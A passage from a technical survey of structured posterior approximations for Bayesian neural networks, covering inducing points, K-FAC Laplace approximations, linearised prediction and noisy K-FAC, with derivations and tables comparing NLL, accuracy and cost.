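Ghosh and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They used a horseshoe prior, which pulls all the weights into an unneeded unit towards zero while leaving other units almost untouched. Under this prior, a unit's weights depend strongly on a scale variable that the unit has, so they put the weights and the scales into one MVG. They note that a diagonal $U$ "fails to capture the necessary correlations" and use $U = \Psi + hh^\top$ instead, where $\Psi$ is diagonal and $h$ is a single vector. The quadratic form then splits into two cheap pieces:

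$$aUa^\top = a\Psi a^\top + (ah)^2.$$

A matrix variate Gaussian posterior takes only slightly longer to compute than a factorised one, and a layer's weights need about $2n + p$ variance parameters instead of $np$.

With the same prior and the same networks of 500 hidden units, the factorised and structured posteriors predicted about equally well on the UCI problems. The structured posterior shrank unneeded units towards zero more strongly, and more consistently across random starts. This was an improvement for Ghosh and colleagues, who mainly wanted to remove such units. The structured posterior added a rank-one correction but also had far fewer variances, so the effects of these two changes on prediction could have offset each other.

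### Pseudo-data that link the layers

Ober and Aitchison (2020), in *Global inducing point variational posteriors for Bayesian neural networks*, argue that the independence between layers is the more serious restriction, because what matters is the function the whole network computes. They keep the pseudo-data, which they call *inducing points*, but learn pseudo-inputs only for the first layer. To sample a network, they draw the first layer's weights, pass the pseudo-inputs through that layer, and use the results as the second layer's pseudo-inputs, and so on up to the output. The distribution of each layer's weights therefore depends on the weights drawn for earlier layers.

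Within a layer, the weights follow a Bayesian linear regression from the pseudo-inputs to learned pseudo-outputs. If $\Phi$ holds the pseudo-inputs as they arrive at the layer, $\Lambda$ is the learned precision of the pseudo-outputs and $U_0$ is the prior covariance of the weights into one unit, the posterior covariance of those weights is

$$(U_0^{-1} + \Phi^\top \Lambda \Phi)^{-1}.$$

Treating the pseudo-outputs as noisy observations removes the 2016 limit on their number. That limit would be especially awkward in a convolutional network, where a single pseudo-image contains many patches and each counts as a pseudo-input.

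The main test used a small residual network with 32 channels in every layer and 500 inducing points, trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. "Local" inducing points are separate for each layer, as in the 2016 model.

| Posterior | NLL | Accuracy | ELBO per data point | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 0.58 | 80.3% | −1.06 | 19 s |
| Local inducing points | 0.62 | 79.0% | −0.84 | 33 s |
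| Mean-field, global inducing points in last layer only | 0.49 | 83.3% | −0.91 | 25 s |
| Global inducing points throughout | 0.40 | 86.7% | −0.68 | 65 s |

The times are for MNIST, because a software fault slowed the method on larger images. Local inducing points improved the ELBO considerably but made predictions slightly worse. With a simpler prior, they improved both the ELBO and the predictions, but the NLL fell only from 0.66 to 0.60. Modelling correlations within each layer thus brought the approximation closer to the posterior without reliably improving predictions. Modelling correlations between layers as well reduced the NLL by almost a third, but training took 3.4 times as long as with mean-field.

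Each sample requires inverting the covariance matrix, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of inputs to a unit. That cube is 24 million for a 3 by 3 convolution over 32 channels, which has 288 inputs, and 98 billion for the example convolution with 4,608 inputs. Ober and Aitchison could not scale the full method to the wide layers of ResNet-18, so they used global inducing points only in its last layer, with data augmentation and a KL term reduced by a factor of 20. Accuracy rose from 87.5% with a mean-field posterior to 92.4%, and the NLL fell from 0.39 to 0.24.

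## Laplace approximations with Kronecker factors

A Laplace approximation can give each layer a matrix variate Gaussian (MVG) without variational training. *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) did this with *Kronecker-factored approximate curvature* (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to train networks faster. K-FAC summarises a layer's curvature in two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. Ignoring the prior, the inverses of these matrices are the MVG's row and column covariances $U$ and $V$.

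### From one example's curvature to two factors

For a dense layer with an $n \times p$ weight matrix and one training example, let $a$ be the column of the layer's $n$ inputs, and $g$ the column of $p$ derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The derivative of the loss with respect to weight $w_{ij}$ is $a_i g_j$, so the gradient for the whole matrix is $ag^\top$. Stacking the columns of this gradient gives the vector $g \otimes a$.

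The exact curvature of the loss has two parts. One comes from the loss function, and the other from the way the network's outputs bend as the weights change. The second part is expensive to compute and can make the curvature negative in some directions, which would imply negative variances, so most Laplace methods drop it. What remains is the *generalised Gauss–Newton matrix* (GGN). For the usual losses it equals the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of the gradient times its own transpose when one samples the labels from the network's predictions. A sampled label affects $g$ but not $a$, so for example number $m$ the layer's block is exactly a Kronecker product:

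$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_m \otimes a_m)(g_m \otimes a_m)^\top\big] = \mathbb{E}[g_m g_m^\top] \otimes a_m a_m^\top = G_m \otimes A_m.$$

The training loss adds up $N$ such blocks, and a sum of Kronecker products is not in general a Kronecker product. K-FAC replaces the average of the products by the product of the averages:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{N} G_m \otimes A_m \;\approx\; N\, G \otimes A, \qquad G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m G_m, \quad A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m A_m.$$

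It also ignores the curvature between layers, so weights in different layers are independent. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, call the replacement "quite crude", because multiplying out the averages pairs each example's inputs with every other example's gradients. (Their printed formula multiplies two sums, which is $N$ times too large unless one of them is an average.)

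A layer with a single weight and two training examples illustrates the error. Suppose the first example has a squared input of 4 and a squared gradient of 0, and the second has 0 and 4. Both products are zero, so the true average curvature is 0. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input, 2, by the average squared gradient, 2, to get a curvature of 4. With a prior precision of 1, the correct variance of the weight is 1, since the data contain no information about it, but K-FAC gives $1/(2 \times 4 + 1) = 0.11$. If the examples are instead (4, 4) and (0, 0), the true average is 8 and K-FAC still gives 4, so its variance is too large (0.11 instead of 0.06). The K-FAC curvature equals the true average minus the covariance between squared input and squared gradient across the training set. It is therefore exact when the two are uncorrelated, including when $G_m$ is the same for every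 example, as in the last layer of a regression network with squared-error loss.

A diagonal approximation does not make this error. It keeps $\sum_m a_i^2 g_j^2$ for each weight, whereas K-FAC replaces that sum with a row term times a column term, the same rank-one pattern that was too restrictive for mean-field variances. K-FAC therefore changes the diagonal entries as well as adding correlations.

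The correlations come from the off-diagonal entries of the factors. In the two-weight example from the first section, training inputs that mostly resemble $(1, -1)$ produce an input factor like

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its inverse gives the two weights a correlation of $+0.9$.

### Convolutions and the size of the factors

A convolution applies the same weights at every location in an image, so the gradient of each weight is a sum over locations. Multiplying two such sums produces terms for every pair of locations, and even one example's curvature is no longer a Kronecker product. Grosse and Martens (2016), in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, recover the product by assuming that:

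- the inputs are independent of the output gradients;
- correlations between two locations depend only on the offset between them;
- output gradients at different locations are uncorrelated.

They concede that the last assumption sounds severe, but found that it described the networks they examined quite well. The input factor then comes from *patches*, the blocks of input values that the filter covers at each location. One multiplies each patch by its own transpose, sums the results over locations and averages over examples. The output factor is the average of $gg^\top$ over examples and locations.

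Grosse and Martens use the second convolution of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as an example. With 48 input channels, 128 output channels and 5 by 5 filters, it has 153,600 weights and 128 biases. The full curvature block has 23.6 billion entries. Grosse and Martens give 60.5 billion because they miscounted the weights. The two Kronecker factors are 1,201 by 1,201 and 128 by 128, and together have 1.46 million entries.

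For the two example layers, the factors have the same shapes as an MVG's full row and column covariances. The table's counts include every entry of each square matrix, about twice the number of distinct entries, and exclude biases.

| | Dense, 1,024 × 1,024 | Convolution, 3 × 3, 512 to 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, and entries of a diagonal | 1,048,576 (4.2 MB) | 2,359,296 (9.4 MB) |
| Input factor, entries | 1,048,576 | 21,233,664 |
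| Output factor, entries | 1,048,576 | 262,144 |
| Both factors, entries | 2,097,152 (8.4 MB) | 21,495,808 (86 MB) |
| Factor entries per weight | 2 | 9.1 |
| Inverting both factors, order of operations | 2 billion | 98 billion |
| Inverting the full block, order of operations | $10^{18}$ | $10^{19}$ |

For the convolution, the factors need nine times the memory of a diagonal. Estimating the input factor takes nine times as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass, or half that with symmetry, because each patch contributes $4{,}608^2$ products to the factor, compared with $4{,}608 \times 512$ multiplications in the forward pass. A Laplace approximation estimates the factors in one pass over the training data, whereas variational methods that use K-FAC must keep updating them during training. These requirements are manageable on large networks. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of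 Deep Learning* (2024) applied a K-FAC Laplace approximation to ResNet-50, which has 25 million parameters.

### Adding the prior without distorting it

A Gaussian prior with precision $\delta$ adds $\delta I$ to the curvature. If $G$ absorbs the factor $N$, the layer's posterior precision is $G \otimes A + \delta I$. Without the prior, the covariance would be $G^{-1} \otimes A^{-1}$, and one could sample from it as from any MVG. But the prior is necessary, since the factors often have directions with almost no curvature, and adding it breaks the Kronecker form. Ritter and colleagues restored the form by giving each factor a share of the prior. Expanding their expression shows what this changes:

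$$(G + \sqrt{\delta} I) \otimes (A + \sqrt{\delta} I) = G \otimes A + \sqrt{\delta}\,(G \otimes I) + \sqrt{\delta}\,(I \otimes A) + \delta I.$$

The two middle terms are not part of the posterior. They are positive semi-definite, so they can only raise the precision and shrink the variance. In a direction where $A$ has eigenvalue 100 and $G$ has eigenvalue 0.01, with $\delta = 1$, the correct precision is $100 \times 0.01 + 1 = 2$. The expression above gives $101 \times 1.01 = 102$, so the variance is 51 times too small. The amount of shrinkage also depends on how the curvature is split between $A$ and $G$, which is arbitrary. If both eigenvalues were 1, the curvature would be the same, but the expression would give a precision of 4.

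This step is called *damping*, and it is common in optimisation, where K-FAC only has to provide a good direction for the next update. Grosse and Martens also use it, with a balancing factor that keeps the unwanted terms small.

Immer and colleagues keep the exact prior by using eigendecompositions. If $G = Q_G D_G Q_G^\top$ and $A = Q_A D_A Q_A^\top$, then

$$G \otimes A + \delta I = (Q_G \otimes Q_A)(D_G \otimes D_A + \delta I)(Q_G \otimes Q_A)^\top.$$

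To draw a sample, one fills an $n \times p$ matrix with standard Gaussian noise and divides entry $(i,j)$ by $\sqrt{\alpha_i\gamma_j + \delta}$, where $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_j$ are eigenvalues of $A$ and $G$, then multiplies by $Q_A$ on the left and $Q_G^\top$ on the right, and adds the trained weight matrix. Decomposing the factors takes time of the same order as inverting them, and storing the eigenvalues takes negligible extra memory. The resulting distribution is slightly more flexible than an MVG because the variances $1/(\alpha_i\gamma_j + \delta)$ need not be a row term times a column term.

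The choice of $\delta$ also matters. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) lists Ritter and colleagues among those who tuned the prior using the log-likelihood of validation data. Immer and colleagues object to adjusting $\delta$ after training, because the trained weights then no longer maximize the posterior that the Gaussian is meant to approximate. Their alternative is to train a separate network for each value of $\delta$.

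### Why sampled networks underfit

Sampling weights from an undamped Laplace posterior can sharply reduce a network's accuracy. Immer and colleagues trained a fully convolutional network to 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they averaged its predictions over weights sampled from the K-FAC posterior, accuracy fell to 21.7%, and the diagonal posterior did equally badly.

They trace the problem to the GGN, which is the exact curvature of a different model. This model replaces the network $f$ by its linear approximation around the trained weights,

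$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x, w) = f(x, \hat w) + J(x)(w - \hat w),$$

where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If a direction in weight space has no effect on the linear model's training outputs at $\hat w$, it has none at any distance, so a large variance there does no harm on the training data. In the real network, the outputs change once the weights have moved far enough.

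For example, a classifier with two parameters outputs $5\tanh(wx + b)$ and is trained on six points, with label 0 for negative $x$ and label 1 for positive $x$. The true posterior contains only positive slopes $w$. A Gaussian around the best slope is symmetric, so it also includes negative slopes, for which the network gets the classes backwards. Averaging over samples with positive and negative slopes makes the prediction less confident.

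Immer and colleagues' remedy is to predict with the linear model as well. Its outputs for an input $x$ are exactly Gaussian, with mean $f(x, \hat w)$ and covariance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance. One draws outputs from this Gaussian and averages the resulting class probabilities. The mean is the trained network's own output, so noise in the weights cannot corrupt it. Without a prior, a dense layer with K-FAC factors contributes

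$$(a^\top A^{-1} a)\,(h^\top G^{-1} h)$$

to the variance of one network output, where $h$ holds the derivatives of that output with respect to the layer's outputs. The first term is large when the layer's input is unlike those it received in training. The drawback is that $J(x)$ has a row for each class, so computing it takes time proportional to the number of weights times the number of classes.

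### Diagonal and K-FAC posteriors on the same networks

Immer and colleagues compared both covariances under both kinds of prediction, and also reran the damped posterior of Ritter and colleagues. The table gives the test NLL, averaged over five random seeds. FashionMNIST is a set of small clothing images. The "mixed" networks have three convolutional and three dense layers, and the fully convolutional network has nine convolutional blocks.

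| Network | Trained weights only | Sampled, diagonal | Sampled, K-FAC | Sampled, damped K-FAC | Linearised, diagonal | Linearised, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense | 0.061 | 0.369 | 0.576 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 0.054 |
| MNIST, mixed | 0.017 | 0.947 | 1.176 | 0.055 | 0.160 | 0.017 |
| FashionMNIST, dense | 0.347 | 0.602 | 0.842 | 0.518 | 0.418 | 0.340 |
| FashionMNIST, mixed | 0.258 | 0.809 | 0.942 | 0.265 | 0.397 | 0.244 |
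| CIFAR-10, mixed | 0.680 | 1.333 | 1.274 | 0.661 | 0.783 | 0.679 |
| CIFAR-10, fully convolutional | 0.605 | 2.110 | 2.114 | 0.588 | 0.968 | 0.601 |

Ritter and colleagues reported that the K-FAC posterior gave better uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data than a diagonal Laplace approximation or dropout, and was more robust to simple adversarial attacks. The rerun partly supports this, since damped K-FAC beat the sampled diagonal on all six networks. But without damping, K-FAC had a worse NLL than the diagonal on four networks, about the same NLL on one, and a better NLL only on the mixed CIFAR-10 network. Most of K-FAC's advantage over the sampled diagonal therefore seems to come from damping, which shrinks the posterior until samples stay close to the trained weights, and not from the correlations it captures between weights.

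With linearised prediction, K-FAC beats the diagonal approximation on every network, often by a wide margin. Damping hardly matters any more: Immer and colleagues found that the NLLs of damped and undamped K-FAC differed by at most 0.003. However, K-FAC improves only slightly on the trained network alone, by at most 0.014, and the diagonal does worse than the trained network in every case. On the fully convolutional network, the diagonal had an accuracy of 80.3% but an ECE of 0.348, so its predictions were far too uncertain.

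A diagonal Laplace approximation gives each weight too little variance, but it can give a sum of weights too much, because it treats the weights as independent and adds their variances. Suppose a unit has $n$ inputs that always equal 1, and each of $N$ training examples contributes one unit of curvature. The data determine the sum of the $n$ weights with a variance of about $1/N$. The diagonal approximation gives each weight a variance of about $1/N$, so their sum has a variance of about $n/N$. With 1,024 inputs, the variance is 1,024 times too large on the inputs for which the data determine the output most precisely. Real inputs are less correlated, so the effect is smaller in practice.

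The size of the gap also depends on how Immer and colleagues tuned $\delta$. They chose it on validation data, but each $\delta$ had also set the weight decay in training, so a larger value would have reduced the diagonal's excess noise but regularised the network more heavily. If they had scaled the diagonal posterior separately, they could have shrunk it until its predictions matched those of the trained network, which had a better NLL than the diagonal in all six cases. The table therefore shows that correlations matter a great deal when the prior fixes the posterior's scale, but it provides less evidence about a diagonal posterior whose scale is tuned freely.

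Immer and colleagues tested eight small classification problems using networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, which were small enough to compute a full covariance. With linearised prediction, the full covariance had a lower NLL than the diagonal on all eight, for example 0.43 against 0.62 and 0.25 against 0.41 on two of them. They then refitted both Gaussians to the linear model by variational inference. After that, each had the lower NLL on four problems, and most of the differences were small. Correlations thus mattered much less once the fitting method took the diagonal restriction into account, which fits what Hinton and van Camp had argued in 1993. On a toy problem with two classes, however, the refitted diagonal was overconfident, whereas the diagonal Laplace approximation was underconfident.

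K-FAC's clearest benefit over the trained network is in detecting unfamiliar images. Immer and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the entropy of the predictions separates test images from images of another data set. With linearised prediction, K-FAC did better than the diagonal approximation on five of the six networks.

| Network | Unfamiliar images | Trained weights only | Linearised, diagonal | Linearised, K-FAC |
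|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense | FashionMNIST | 0.806 | 0.913 | 0.970 |
| FashionMNIST, dense | MNIST | 0.869 | 0.910 | 0.907 |
| FashionMNIST, mixed | MNIST | 0.864 | 0.944 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed | House numbers | 0.809 | 0.699 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-10, fully convolutional | House numbers | 0.792 | 0.743 | 0.843 |

On the three MNIST and FashionMNIST networks in the table, the diagonal approximation achieved most or all of the gain. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than the trained network. Shrinking its covariance would probably not have raised it to K-FAC's 0.843 on the fully convolutional network, because the trained weights scored only 0.792.

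Immer and colleagues also tried a version that includes correlations between layers. A linear model with a Gaussian prior on its weights is equivalent to a Gaussian process, so one can compute with an $M \times M$ matrix over training examples instead of a covariance over weights. With $M = 3{,}200$ examples, the fully convolutional network reached an NLL of 0.555 and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 0.601 and 0.084 for K-FAC. Immer and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the full covariance. But after training, they used validation data to rescale this version's prior but not K-FAC's, so the cause remains uncertain.

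### Choosing the prior from the training data

The two factors have a use besides prediction. A Laplace approximation also estimates the *marginal likelihood* $p(D)$, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. For $d$ weights and a posterior precision matrix $P$,

$$\log p(D) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat w) + \log p(\hat w) + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det P.$$

A model scores well if it fits the data and does not need its weights to be very precise. One can therefore choose the prior precision, or even the architecture, without validation data. The obstacle is the determinant, which for a general matrix takes time proportional to $d^3$. With K-FAC, each layer contributes

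$$\log\det(G \otimes A + \delta I) = \sum_{i,j} \log(\alpha_i\gamma_j + \delta).$$

Once the factors are decomposed, trying another $\delta$ requires computing only one term per weight. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) points out that many such updates can share the initial decomposition. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) uses the marginal likelihood estimate as a training signal to learn which transformations of an input should leave the prediction unchanged.

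A diagonal approximation makes the determinant even faster to compute, but it biases the estimated marginal likelihood downward. The determinant of a positive definite matrix never exceeds the product of its diagonal entries, so dropping the correlations can only lower the estimate. For two weights with correlation 0.9, this lowers the log marginal likelihood by $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 0.19 = 0.83$. The bias grows with the strength of the correlations, so a diagonal estimate will tend to favour models whose weights are less correlated, whether or not they explain the data better.

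### Treating only the last layer as random

Daxberger and colleagues tested most combinations of these choices on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and released the software library `laplace`. They found that diagonal approximations "perform significantly worse than KFAC" and advised against them. Their default applies K-FAC to the last layer only and leaves the other weights fixed at their trained values. For already trained networks, this usually predicted better than a posterior over all the weights because it underfitted less. The outputs before the softmax are linear in the last layer's weights, so the linear model is exact for a last-layer posterior.

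The last layer can also be small enough to do without the K-FAC approximation. With 512 features and 10 classes, it has 5,120 weights, and a full covariance has 26 million entries and takes 105 megabytes. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, as in an ImageNet version of ResNet-50, a full covariance would have 4.2 trillion entries, while the two Kronecker factors have 5.2 million.

In Daxberger and colleagues' timings, the last-layer version added almost no time to ordinary training and prediction. Mean-field VI, ensembles of separately trained networks and a Monte Carlo sampling method took two to five times as long as a single network. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights from late in training, took almost twice as long to train and more than ten times as long to predict with 30 samples.

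The next table shows their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on unfamiliar images. Lower confidence and higher AUC are better here.

| Method | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 76.1% | 92.1 |
| Mean-field VI | 58.8% | 88.7 |
| SWAG | 68.1% | 91.3 |
| Last layer, K-FAC | 69.0% | 92.2 |
| Last layer, full covariance | 55.7% | 92.4 |
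| Ensemble | 65.4% | 94.0 |

Both last-layer posteriors made the network less overconfident, but neither improved its ability to tell familiar from unfamiliar images by more than the standard error of about 0.5. The two differ in more than their covariance, because the full version uses the *empirical Fisher* matrix, which is computed from the training labels instead of sampled ones. Daxberger and colleagues found that this matrix gave better results on unfamiliar data and somewhat worse results on ordinary test data.

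They also applied last-layer Laplace to larger networks on data that differed from the training data, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from new regions, both with a convolutional network called DenseNet-121. Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the trained network alone and about as good as temperature scaling, which divides all the outputs by a single tuned number. A better calibration score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a covariance is useful, since temperature scaling does about as well with one extra parameter.

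Correlations across all the layers may matter more when a network learns several tasks in sequence, using the posterior from each task as the prior for the next. On ten versions of MNIST with differently shuffled pixels, K-FAC Laplace over all the weights reached about 96% accuracy after the last task. It was the best method Daxberger and colleagues tested, but VOGN, a variational method with a diagonal covariance, was close behind.

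Some researchers still use diagonal approximations despite the advice against them. In *Laplace Approximation with Diagonalized Hessian for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Gui, Zhao and colleagues (2021) combined a diagonal approximation with linearised prediction to detect objects in driving scenes. They reported faster inference and convincing results. In such an application, the time per image may determine which approximation to use.

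### A fully correlated posterior for vision transformers

K-FAC leaves out correlations between layers and approximates those within a layer. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024) argue in *Bayes without Underfitting* that both simplifications cause underfitting. A large network has more weights than its training data can determine, so the weights can move in many directions without changing the linear model's predictions on any training example. These directions form the *null space* of the GGN. When the labels contain little noise, the posterior should vary almost only within this space, but diagonal and K-FAC posteriors generally also vary outside it.

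K-FAC can assign curvature to many directions that have none. A network with ten classes and 50,000 training images has a GGN of rank at most 500,000. The example convolution alone has 2.36 million weights, so at least 1.86 million directions in that layer have no curvature. Its K-FAC factors are only 4,608 and 512 wide, and millions of image patches will normally give both of them full rank, so K-FAC assigns some curvature to every direction. If the sizes of inputs and gradients are uncorrelated, K-FAC's total curvature is correct, so the directions that the data do determine must on average get too little curvature and too much noise.

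Miani and colleagues instead use the covariance

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{\alpha}\big(I - \mathcal{P}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the projection onto the directions that have curvature and $\alpha$ is the prior precision. This has the same form as the covariance that a noise-free pseudo-input produced for two weights, which fixed their difference and left their sum uncertain. Under linearised prediction, every sample reproduces the trained network's outputs on the training set exactly, so accuracy there cannot fall. The drawback is that the posterior has no uncertainty about any training example, including mislabelled ones. Miani and colleagues restrict the argument to data with little noise, such as images.

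Nobody can store $\mathcal{P}$ for a large network, since it has a row and a column for every weight. The method splits the training data into small batches and projects a random vector onto the null space of each batch in turn. Repeating the cycle converges to the null space that all the batches share. The costs fall very differently from those of the other Laplace approximations:

| | Diagonal | K-FAC | Projected posterior |
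|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations | None | Within each layer | All weights |
| Memory beyond the trained weights | One number per weight | Two square factors per layer | One number per weight, plus small matrices for the training data |
| Preparation | One pass over the data | One pass, then decomposing the factors | Inverting one small matrix per batch |
| Work per sample | One multiplication per weight | Two matrix products per layer | Several passes over the training data |

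With $t$ cycles, drawing one sample from the projected posterior takes about as long as training for $t$ epochs, whereas the time to draw a K-FAC sample doesn't depend on the size of the training set. Memory is also a problem when there are many classes, because the small matrices hold at least one number per training example for every pair of classes. That is 5 million numbers for CIFAR-10 but 1.3 trillion for ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes. Miani and colleagues offer a further approximation that needs only one number per example, and they scaled the approach to vision transformers with 28 million parameters. A posterior with correlations between all the weights is therefore feasible at that size, if there is enough compute for a form of retraining for every sample.

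## Noisy K-FAC and variational training with Kronecker factors

A Laplace approximation computes its Kronecker factors once, after training, whereas K-FAC, which began as an optimiser, computes the same two matrices throughout training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2017) showed in *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* that such an optimiser already does most of the computation needed for variational inference. Adding random noise to the weights at every step, with the noise covariance taken from the optimiser's curvature matrix, makes the optimiser approximately maximise the ELBO. The K-FAC version, *noisy K-FAC*, fits an MVG with full row and column factors, which Louizos and Welling had considered too computationally demanding.

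### From the ELBO to a second-order step with noise

*Natural gradient* ascent limits how much a probability distribution changes in each step, measured by KL divergence, whereas ordinary gradient ascent limits how far the parameters move. The distribution is the network's predictions when K-FAC trains an ordinary network, but in VI it is the approximate posterior $q$, a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and precision matrix $P$. Moving the mean by a given distance changes a narrow Gaussian more than a wide one, so the natural gradient for $\mu$ is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the covariance $P^{-1}$.

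The objective is the ELBO with its KL term weighted by $\lambda$, where $\lambda = 1$ gives standard Bayesian inference. The derivation has four steps.

**Gradients as averages.** For any smooth function $f$ of the weights, the derivatives of its average under $q$ are themselves averages:

$$\nabla_\mu \mathbb{E}_q[f(w)] = \mathbb{E}_q[\nabla f(w)], \qquad \nabla_\Sigma \mathbb{E}_q[f(w)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla^2 f(w)].$$

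**Natural gradients.** With a prior of mean zero and precision $\delta$, the natural gradients of the objective are

$$\tilde\nabla_\mu = P^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla \log p(D \mid w) - \lambda\delta w], \qquad \tilde\nabla_P = -\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla^2 \log p(D \mid w)] + \lambda\delta I - \lambda P.$$

For $\lambda = 1$, the second one is zero when $P$ equals the curvature of the regularised loss averaged over $q$. A Laplace approximation instead uses the curvature at a single point.

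**A curvature matrix that stays positive.** As with Laplace approximations, the exact curvature can imply negative variances, and it is undefined where an activation function has a kink. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace it with the Fisher matrix, and estimate that with a moving average $\bar F$. If $v = \nabla_w \log p(y \mid x, w)$ is the gradient for one example, then

$$\bar F \leftarrow (1-\beta)\bar F + \beta\, vv^\top, \qquad P = \frac{N}{\lambda}\bar F + \delta I.$$

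**One sample per step.** Replacing the average over $q$ with a single draw gives the update for the mean:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, P^{-1}), \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + \rho\,(\bar F + \tau I)^{-1}(v - \tau w), \qquad \tau = \frac{\lambda\delta}{N},$$

where $\rho$ is the step size. Without the sampling, this is an ordinary second-order update with weight decay and damping. The strength of the damping, $\tau$, comes from the prior. The weight $\lambda$ also has a simple effect: setting it to 0.1 gives the covariance that one would get from ten times as much data.

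### The curvature matrix determines the posterior

A full $\bar F$ is as impractical as a full covariance. Any restriction on $\bar F$ carries over to $P$, so choosing a cheaper optimiser also chooses a posterior family:

| Curvature matrix | Optimiser without noise | Posterior | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Natural gradient | Full covariance | Noisy natural gradient |
| Diagonal | Similar to Adam | Mean-field | Noisy Adam |
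| One Kronecker product per layer | K-FAC | MVG for each layer | Noisy K-FAC |
| Kronecker factors linking adjacent layers | Block-tridiagonal K-FAC | Correlations within and between adjacent layers | Block-tridiagonal version |

Adam is a standard optimiser that divides each weight's step by the square root of a moving average of its squared gradient. Noisy Adam omits the square root. Zhang and colleagues argue that this omission affects the speed of training but not the solution, so noisy Adam should shrink the variances of correlated weights like any other mean-field method.

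Diagonal methods of this type now train large networks. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) reports that IVON, which estimates the diagonal curvature from the weight noise instead of squared gradients, took almost the same time as the standard optimiser AdamW on GPT-2 and ResNet-50. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) attributes IVON's small overhead mainly to sampling the weights.

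### The noisy K-FAC algorithm

As before, $A$ is a layer's input factor, $G$ its output-gradient factor and $M$ its $n \times p$ mean matrix. Each factor gets a share of the damping:

$$A_\tau = A + \pi\sqrt{\tau}\,I, \qquad G_\tau = G + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\tau}\,I,$$

where the number $\pi$ balances the two (it is not the circle constant). The layer's posterior covariance is $\frac{\lambda}{N}\,G_\tau^{-1} \otimes A_\tau^{-1}$. Training repeats these steps:

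1. **Sample the weights.** Fill a matrix $E$ with standard Gaussian noise and set $W = M + \sqrt{\lambda/N}\,A_\tau^{-1/2} E\, G_\tau^{-1/2}$.
2. **Compute the gradient.** Run the network on a mini-batch with the sampled weights, backpropagate, and set $V = \nabla_W \log p(y \mid x, W) - \tau W$.
3. **Update the factors**, every $T_{\mathrm{stats}}$ steps: $A \leftarrow (1-\beta)A + \beta\,aa^\top$ and $G \leftarrow (1-\beta)G + \beta\,gg^\top$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $g$ the gradient at its output. The gradients for $G$ use labels sampled from the network's predictions.
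4. **Invert the factors**, every $T_{\mathrm{inv}}$ steps.
5. **Update the mean.** Set $M \leftarrow M + \rho\,A_\tau^{-1} V\, G_\tau^{-1}$.

In step 1, noisy Adam scales each weight's noise separately. In step 3, it squares each weight's gradient instead of building two matrices. It skips the matrix inversion in step 4, and in step 5 it divides each entry of $V$ by a number. Together, these steps take a few operations per weight.

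For their image experiments, Zhang and colleagues used $T_{\mathrm{stats}} = 10$ and $T_{\mathrm{inv}} = 200$. The table gives the estimated savings from these intervals on the two example layers, in billions of multiplications. The estimates assume a mini-batch of 128 and a convolution applied at 14 by 14 locations, and they exclude the extra backward pass for the sampled labels.

| Work | How often | Dense, 1,024 × 1,024 | Convolution, 3 × 3, 512 to 512 |
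|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward and backward pass | Every step | 0.4 | 178 |
| Sampling the weights | Every step | 1.1 | 6 |
| Updating the mean | Every step | 2.1 | 12 |
| Updating both factors | Every 10 steps | 0.3 | 539 |
| Inverting both factors | Every 200 steps | 2.1 | 98 |
| **Average per step** | | **3.7** | **250** |

Inversion for the convolution takes 98 billion operations, but spreading it over 200 steps reduces that to a negligible half a billion or so per step. The convolution would need 4.7 times the arithmetic of ordinary training if all the work were done at every step, but it needs 1.4 times with these intervals. The dense layer still needs nine times as much as ordinary training, because sampling and the mean update multiply large matrices at every step, however rarely the factors change. The ratio is lower for convolutions because they reuse the same weights at many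 locations, so their ordinary pass takes more arithmetic relative to this extra work.

The drawback is that the covariance stays fixed for 200 steps while the mean moves. Zhang and colleagues found that this did not significantly slow optimisation per step, but they did not report its effect on the uncertainty estimates.

### Where the algorithm departs from the ELBO

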